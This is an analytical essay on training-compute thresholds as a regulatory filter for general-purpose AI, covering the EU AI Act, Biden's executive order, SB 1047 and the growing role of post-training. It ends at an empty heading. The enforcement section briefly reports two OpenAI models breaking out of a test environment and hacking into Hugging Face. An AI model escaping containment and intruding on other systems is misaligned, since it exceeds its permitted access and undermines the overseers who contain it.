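# Heim and Koessler's case for training-compute thresholds, and how such thresholds fared

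## What training compute is, and the argument for using it as a first filter

A training-compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an AI model once the number of arithmetic operations used to train it passes a fixed total. Governments began adopting such rules in 2023 to pick out the few most powerful general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT) from the thousands that developers release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise.

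Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research organisation, wrote one of the most detailed defences of training-compute thresholds. Heim (2024) first published a solo article in April 2024, *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, setting out the views he had formed over a year of discussions with governments and think tanks. He said it might turn into something more authoritative, and in August it became a paper with Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Researchers remain divided on thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts Heim and Koessler among the supporters of well-made thresholds and Sara Hooker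 among those who would avoid them. It also identifies a third group who would accept thresholds only in combination with closer proxies for risk.

### Counting operations

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most of them are operations on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals), so compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip speed is measured in a unit that is easy to confuse with it, FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compare compute to the distance a car has travelled. A slow chip that runs for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one that runs for a month.

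Take Nvidia's A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week (604,800 seconds) that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running flat out for ten weeks. Real chips never run flat out for long, because they wait for data and for one another. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) correct for this with the formula

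C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average. The Commission's own examples put U at 50%, and at that rate the A100 run needs about 106,000 chip-weeks.

A developer can also work from the design of the model, without knowing anything about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

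Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 × 10^9 times 15.6 × 10^12 is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. That is above the EU's threshold, below the American one, and about 120 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

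The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active ones. A small model trained on enough tokens can take more compute than a much larger one. The same paper estimates that Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3, though it has only about a hundredth as many parameters.

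Developers use compute at several points in a model's life. Pre-training is the first and (at least in 2024) by far the largest training run, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training covers any later training, such as fine-tuning the model to follow instructions or write better code. Heim advised regulators to count only pre-training, but the EU counts both. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer requests. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but answers to hundreds of millions of users can add up to more than the training took. A developer can also get better answers by letting the model compute longer on each one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, found no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference compute.

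### Six reasons for choosing compute

Heim and Koessler first claim that training compute tracks risk, the premise they defend with the most reservations. They reason that more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss brings more capability, and more capability brings more risk.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and its link to compute is the firmest of the three. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, provided the developer enlarges the model and its training data in the right proportion. In the simplest form of these scaling laws, loss is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a small positive number, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. A rule-maker who cares about large differences between models can therefore measure compute in powers of ten.

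Loss translates into capability much less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers dispute that anything sudden happens inside the model and attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. Pistillo and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a nearly right sum is still wrong. I don't think a regulator needs to wait for that dispute to be settled, because on either view nobody can tell from a compute total what a model will be able to do.

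The last link, from capability to risk, depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it, how good the defences are, and whether the same ability helps defenders more than attackers. Some dangerous models also need very little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Because compute tracks risk so loosely, Heim and Koessler themselves call it a "very crude proxy". Heim had nonetheless seen some merit in a crude measure, because evaluations test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A large compute total shows only that a great deal of work went into a system, but that is a reason for caution about abilities nobody has looked for yet.

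The next premise is that training compute is easy to measure, and the two formulas support it. Agreeing on what to count is harder. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute they spend on generating private synthetic data, even for samples they throw away, but lets them leave out safety testing and failed experiments. It accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. Heim argued in April that precision matters little when training runs grow by orders of magnitude, and he is plainly right about Llama 3, which is at almost four times the EU's threshold. But a developer who estimates 8 × 10^24 can't be sure of being under the threshold, because with a 30% error the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25.

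Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A company can train a model to do badly on a known test without making it any weaker, but cutting the training compute generally produces a worse model. This holds only while methods stay the same, since a better algorithm gets more out of each operation. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another exception. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute that trained the larger model, so the smaller one can gain ability from it without that compute being added to its total.

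A developer might try to hide a large training run by splitting it among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a part. Heim argues that this would be hard because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, the developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and would have to coordinate them all without anyone noticing. This is a good argument about models far above the threshold, but a run at one and a half times the threshold would need only two providers.

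The fourth premise, which supports the case most, is that companies know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Training a leading model ties up tens of thousands of chips, so they plan the run in detail. A regulator can then ask for precautions during training itself, such as security against theft of the model. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Some people have tried to forecast the results, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts too unreliable to use.

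Heim and Koessler also argue that outsiders can check compute without seeing a company's secrets. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, and they can tell that a customer has used an enormous amount of compute without learning anything about the customer's data or the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it examined rely on self-reported figures from developers and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

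Finally, training with more compute costs more, so a compute threshold can spare universities and small firms the regulatory burden. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. These figures look low. Heim's April article assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and called that optimistic. Even at that price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million if the chips run at 50% of their peak. The estimates also leave out staff and all experiments before the final run. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $14 million at Heim and Koessler's rate, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developing it cost "much more" than $100 million. Underestimating the cost doesn't weaken this argument, since it means that organisations above the threshold are richer than the estimate implies.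 Falling chip prices do weaken it, because they will eventually bring smaller organisations above a fixed threshold.

### How compute compares with the alternatives

Only the first of these premises is about danger. The others are about whether a regulator can run the system, and the balance shows in the table that Heim and Koessler drew up to compare possible metrics. They present it as a first-pass ranking. These are seven of its eleven rows:

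| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Measurable before development | Externally verifiable | Correlation with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium | Medium to high |
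| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

Heim and Koessler rate training compute only "medium" for correlation with risk, below capability evaluations and well below direct estimates of risk. Heim's April table had rated it "medium to high", and they lowered the rating over the summer. Compute scores best on nearly every other criterion. Whether it is the best metric overall depends on how the criteria are weighted, and Heim and Koessler weight them according to what the metric is for. An initial filter has to be something regulators can measure easily and early. That rules out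 capability evaluations, which take a lot of expert work and give different answers depending on how the tester words a prompt. It also rules out user numbers, which nobody knows before release.

Heim and Koessler find effective compute the most promising alternative. It adjusts the raw total for improvements in method by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. This requires a way to judge which models are equally good, and if that is a benchmark, effective compute has all the weaknesses of benchmarks. Publishing the figure could also reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute internally and advise regulators not to use it for now.

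### What crossing the line should trigger

The resulting scheme has two stages. When a model crosses the compute threshold, its developer notifies the regulator, tests what the model can do and assesses the risks. Capability thresholds then determine which safeguards the model needs, based on any dangerous abilities the tests find, such as hacking. Ideally, direct estimates of risk would guide this second stage, but Heim and Koessler think they are too immature to do more than inform the decision. A model below the compute threshold is subject only to the general and sector-specific laws that apply to all AI.

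Heim divides the work this way partly for legal reasons. Developers need to know in advance whether a set of rules applies to them, and they can calculate training compute before training starts. The specific requirements can then depend on test results and on how people will use the model. Regulators may still want some precautions before the results arrive, and in Heim and Koessler's scheme these can be dropped if the model proves safe. Heim was also willing to use compute as the only criterion when the threshold is high and the requirement is light, such as requiring cloud companies to check the identity of their very largest customers.

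Under this design, missing a dangerous model is a much worse error than flagging a harmless one. A harmless model above the threshold means some paperwork and a round of testing for its developer, but a dangerous model below it gets no special scrutiny, and the second stage cannot correct the error because the model never reaches it. A loose link between compute and risk is therefore acceptable only if the threshold is low enough to include the dangerous models.

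Thresholds of this kind are common in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats them as a standard way to set the scope of regulation, but notes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold cuts at a single point. Heim and Koessler compare training-compute thresholds with the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A platform with 44 million users is hardly safer than one with 46 million, but users are easy to count and the largest platforms can do the most damage. The comparison is good on administrative grounds but weaker on substance. The number of users is part of the harm itself, since each one is another person a harmful platform can reach, whereas an additional training operation harms nobody unless all three links of the chain hold.

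## Three legal uses of a threshold: the EU AI Act, the US executive order and SB 1047

Three measures attach different consequences to crossing a compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut that presumption. President Biden's executive order required a company to send the government information if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have imposed a full set of safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

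Heim and Koessler argue that requirements should be less burdensome and easier to reverse when the metric that triggers them is crude, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. It therefore matters how much each instrument required based on compute alone, and whether anyone could correct the result when a model was misclassified.

| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
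|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | Reports to the government | Safety duties, starting before training |
| Way out for a harmless model | Rebuttal | None | None in the final text |
| Way in for a dangerous model below it | Designation by the Commission | None, short of a new definition | None, short of a new threshold |
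| Outcome | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Vetoed in September 2024 |

### The EU's rebuttable presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the EU AI Act's text as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Elsewhere, the Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the threshold is fixed while the leading models improve, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them over time, and its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name) has a better argument that the presumption is wrong.

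Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so they will usually know before the model meets the condition. Notice may be due before training ends, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Early notice lets the Commission ask about precautions during training, as Heim and Koessler intended.

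With its notification, the provider may argue that its model should be exempt from the classification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced models, or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

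Heim and Koessler welcomed the option to rebut the presumption as a natural complement to a crude proxy, because it would let a provider drop its precautions if tests showed its model to be safe. Article 52 is more restrictive than their reading suggests, since it allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally" and sets the Commission no deadline for deciding. A provider that notifies the Commission before training ends can send only forecasts, not test results, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts unreliable. Article 52 expressly offers a later reassessment to providers whose models the Commission has designated, but not to those whose models crossed the threshold and whose rebuttals it rejected. If the Commission hardly ever accepts a rebuttal, the duties will in practice apply to almost every model above the 10^25 threshold.

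The Act handles models below the threshold better. The Commission can designate a model of any size if it is as capable as the most advanced models or has a comparable impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after the Act's scientific panel alerts it. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. The number of users is known too late for an initial filter, but it can inform a decision about a model already in use. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

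The Commission can designate a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses, but only if somebody notices the model. In principle, a provider must also notify the Commission if a model below the threshold matches the most advanced ones, but the provider has to judge this itself, against a standard with no numerical cutoff. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

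### From classification to safeguards

Four duties follow from the classification. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an online copy of that part of the Act, the provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
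- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The first and third of these fit easily with the idea of an initial filter because they produce information. Mitigation and cybersecurity go beyond that, which Heim and Koessler recognized as a difficulty. They hoped the code of practice, which sets out how providers can comply, would make the required safeguards depend on test results.

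The code that the Commission published in July 2025 largely does this. A company that signs it writes a safety and security framework that defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. The company tests the model against those tiers, chooses safeguards to match, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also name the people responsible for four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whether a company has to go through this process depends on compute, but what it then has to do depends on the risk it finds. This is very close to the two-stage scheme, though it has the weakness that the company itself proposes where the tiers lie.

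Signing the code also brings less legal protection than Heim and Koessler expected. They wrote that it would give providers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only formal European standards have that effect, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

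### Enforcement and unreleased models

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

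The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act that summer. It postponed rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions, but left Articles 51, 52 and 55 unchanged. The most closely related change concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that small can examine only a few models closely, which is a good practical reason to have a filter. Its size also makes the Commission depend heavily on what companies tell it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog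 post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the new powers.

OpenAI later disclosed that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. In response, Andrš (2026) asks in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the Act applies to models that a company never releases, and warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports the warning. It describes an exception for models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights.

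The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company that runs a commercial service on an unreleased model is therefore probably covered by the rules, while one that only experiments with the model can reasonably argue that it isn't. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The answer matters a good deal for a compute threshold, because early notice was supposed to be its main advantage and companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release.

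### The executive order's reporting trigger

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required much less of developers. Companies working on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it). They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and say what they had done in response.

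For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. That is less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 and would have been far too low for language models. But a specialised biological model can be dangerous with much less general ability, so the order in effect adjusted the threshold for the type of risk. This only partly solves the problem of small dangerous models. The drug-discovery tool MegaSyn, for example, worked with chemical structures, so the biological threshold would not have covered it, whatever its size.

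Heim and Koessler judged the US executive order to be in line with their proposal. Reporting lets the government see what companies are building. The order did not require red-teaming, but a company with no results to report would look irresponsible, and they considered that pressure reasonable. However, the order contained only the first half of their scheme. It set no capability threshold, and its reporting provisions gave officials no power to demand safeguards if tests revealed something alarming. A very crude metric can be good enough for requirements this light.

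The Commerce Department, which was in charge of the reports, proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Companies that were training a model above 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the department every quarter and then answer its questions. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which also ended the order's reporting requirement.

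The threshold had hardly been tested when Trump revoked the order. Heim and Koessler wrote that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, although researchers had estimated that one biological model was above 10^23. The order had set the threshold above every known model so that reporting would be in place for the next generation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, later estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26, but xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The revocation is poor evidence for or against compute as a metric, because it covered the entire order, most of which had nothing to do with thresholds.

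### SB 1047 and the boundary of duties

California's bill used the same number to impose much heavier obligations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text sent to the governor, defines a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer calculates the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. At the rental price Heim assumed in April 2024, with chips running at half their peak, 10^26 operations cost almost exactly $100 million, so the two thresholds were nearly equal at first. If the price of computing halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, and the cost test alone would then decide which models the bill covered.

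Under a second test, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties of its developer. Below that level, the original developer would still have had a duty of reasonable care over what others might make from its model. The EU sets a similar threshold at one third of the original model's training compute, whereas California's threshold was the same for every model.

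Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

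Many of these duties depended on how dangerous the model was. The bill required "reasonable care" and protections appropriate to the model's risks, so a developer whose tests found nothing alarming could have used lighter safeguards. But the shutdown capability, the protocol and the annual audit would have applied to every covered model for as long as it was in use, even if it proved harmless. Unlike Heim and Koessler's scheme, SB 1047 gave developers no way to drop these three requirements.

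The version of SB 1047 that the California senate passed in May 2024 contained a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could reasonably rule out that a model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability. Developers could claim it before training, for instance by showing that the model would be no more capable than one already known to be safe, or after training, based on capability tests. It resembled the EU's rebuttal, except that developers certified the exemption themselves and took the legal risk of being wrong. The state assembly removed it that summer while softening the bill in other ways. The amended bill was easier for companies to comply with, but developers could no longer use test results to exempt a model that exceeded the compute threshold.

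Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating models by their cost and size could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

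Supporters of the bill, including its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had stressed throughout that the thresholds were meant to spare start-ups and universities, which don't spend $100 million on a training run. This only partly answers Newsom's point about small models. It explains why the bill left them out, but a small model that can help make a weapon is no less dangerous when its developer has little money. Heim and Koessler would leave such models to other laws, and they think most AI rules should not depend on compute. On that view, Newsom's point was a reason to pass further laws alongside SB 1047, since removing the bill's threshold would have extended it to the developers its supporters wanted to protect.

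His complaint about context is also weaker than it looks, because the bill was about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, and a model able to assist with those is dangerous in almost any setting where the wrong person can use it. Context matters greatly for other harms, such as discrimination in hiring or lending. The veto message would have been more convincing if it had made the narrower objection that a developer who had shown a large model to be harmless still had to comply with the bill.

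## Whether training compute still tracks capability

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

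Hooker doubted that training compute tracks capability, mainly because developers can improve a model in many ways that add little to its training compute. They can clean the data, fine-tune on good examples, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. She pointed out that small recent models often beat much larger old ones, as when Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is narrower, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Meta's model, released seven months later, used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale, so she saw no good reason to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

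Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and cite her on the point, but they think it is good enough for an initial filter.

That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but not to the worry that they miss capable ones. Llama 3 8B was not one of these, because it was far weaker than the best models of 2024. The reply fails only if models near the frontier start to fall below the threshold, and Heim and Koessler's expectations made this seem unlikely. They expected post-training to take little compute, thought it unlikely to let a model skip generations of scaling, and expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

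### The growing share of post-training

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute when they wrote. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at 200%. They added that scaling laws had only been established for pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator who counted fine-tuning would have to re-measure every version.

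The 1% figure fits Llama 3's largest model well. In 2025 Heim, Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla estimated the model's fine-tuning compute in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They assumed about 9,000 training steps with 16,000 examples each, at 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per example. That comes to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 for pre-training.

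Reinforcement learning changed how training compute is divided. A model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, so most of the compute can go into making the attempts. The 2025 study cites AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11, roughly 500 times less.

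Language models also learn slowly from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether its answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. Developers have used it anyway because it teaches skills that predicting text doesn't. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. This was about 25% of the compute it used on pre-training, well above the 2024 maximum of 14%. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning taking about as much compute as pre-training.

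The EU had already chosen to count training compute cumulatively. A recital of the AI Act counts compute from all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and the European Commission expanded this into counting rules in an annex to its guidelines. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends 2.4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. It also spends 1.2 × 10^24 on generating practice problems, which it keeps private and could reuse for other models, but it throws nine out of ten of them away. Safety testing takes another 0.3 × 10^24. The total depends on whose rules the company follows (all figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP):

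| Use of compute | 2024 advice | 2025 study | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Private practice problems | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Safety testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total counted | 7.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

Only the Commission's rules put this model above 10^25 operations, because they include the discarded problems. Counting only the tenth that the company kept would give 9.5 × 10^24. The rules exclude problems that anyone can download and the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. They count every operation equally, however precise the arithmetic, so a company that switches to less precise arithmetic to get more operations out of the same chips reaches the threshold sooner.

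The study by Heim and his co-authors recommends a rule between the two, which counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The rule includes reinforcement learning but not the generation of reusable data. Techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute need no detailed tracking unless the regulator asks for it, which addresses most of the worry raised in 2024 about re-measuring every fine-tuned version.

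This reverses the advice to count pre-training alone. The Act already required cumulative counting, so the authors weren't free to recommend otherwise, and they note that not all of them agree with every claim. But they say that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, and that a year earlier they probably wouldn't have foreseen a shift like DeepSeek's. They still want to use compute as a filter to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any one time, and would raise the threshold to 10^26 for that purpose, but they no longer recommend it for tracking a particular level of ability.

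Counting pre-training alone would also give companies a reason to move compute into post-training. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author on an early scaling-laws paper, raised a similar objection to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had proposed that companies pace themselves by pre-training loss, pausing at agreed levels until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that this measure ignores reinforcement learning. A limit on it could lead companies to build smaller pre-trained models and train them more afterwards, which might reduce safety.

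### Reasoning models and skipped generations

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, a month after Heim and Koessler's paper. Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A new generation usually takes about ten times the compute of the last, so the top of that range is equivalent to more than one generation's increase in compute.

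Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an Anthropic index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4o, has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. OpenAI gained 10 points over GPT-4o from extra pre-training and 22 from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, also with hardly any change in loss.

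On these numbers, o3 skipped a generation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluations used different configurations, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But o3's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5 is large compared with the gains between most of these models.

How much this weakens a threshold depends on how much compute went into o3's reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hasn't published. If it was as much as pre-training used, a cumulative count doubles and the EU's method captures some of the change. If it was nearer to DeepSeek's share, the count rises by a quarter, which is small on a scale of powers of ten, even though the model may have improved by more than a generation. The 2025 study concludes from R1 that the gains were out of proportion to the compute, but warns that this is a single case.

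Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a lower limit on its capabilities but no upper limit. Something similar seems to be true of compute. A regulator can be fairly confident that a model trained with a huge amount of compute is capable, but can't conclude that a model trained with a modest amount is weak. This is a problem for a filter, which is meant to screen out weak models.

Pre-training still matters because post-training builds on it. The 2025 study describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Developers had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test. However, small models like this seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects, so the gain is narrow. The thresholds are meant for general-purpose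 models, which still require a large pre-training run.

Pre-training has also kept improving. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early on that laws relied on pre-training as the path to more capable models just as it might be "hitting a wall". Caputo was right that companies were turning to reasoning, but there is less evidence that pre-training has hit a wall. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) points to data that OpenAI published in November 2026, in which each newer generation of its models predicts unseen code better than the last.

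Reasoning also made inference compute much more important. When OpenAI introduced o1, its chart for AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, showed accuracy rising from roughly 20% to 80% as the model used about a hundred times more compute per problem. No existing threshold takes this into account. The Commission counts the compute used to generate an answer if the company generates it privately to train on, but not if it generates the same answer for a customer. A model's legal status therefore doesn't depend on how long users can run it.

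For models above the training threshold, capability tests could capture some of the capability that inference compute adds, because evaluators can give a model as much of it as a determined user might buy. A rule based only on inference compute would be hard to apply before release, because the amount used depends on what people do with the model afterwards.

### How gradual the change has been

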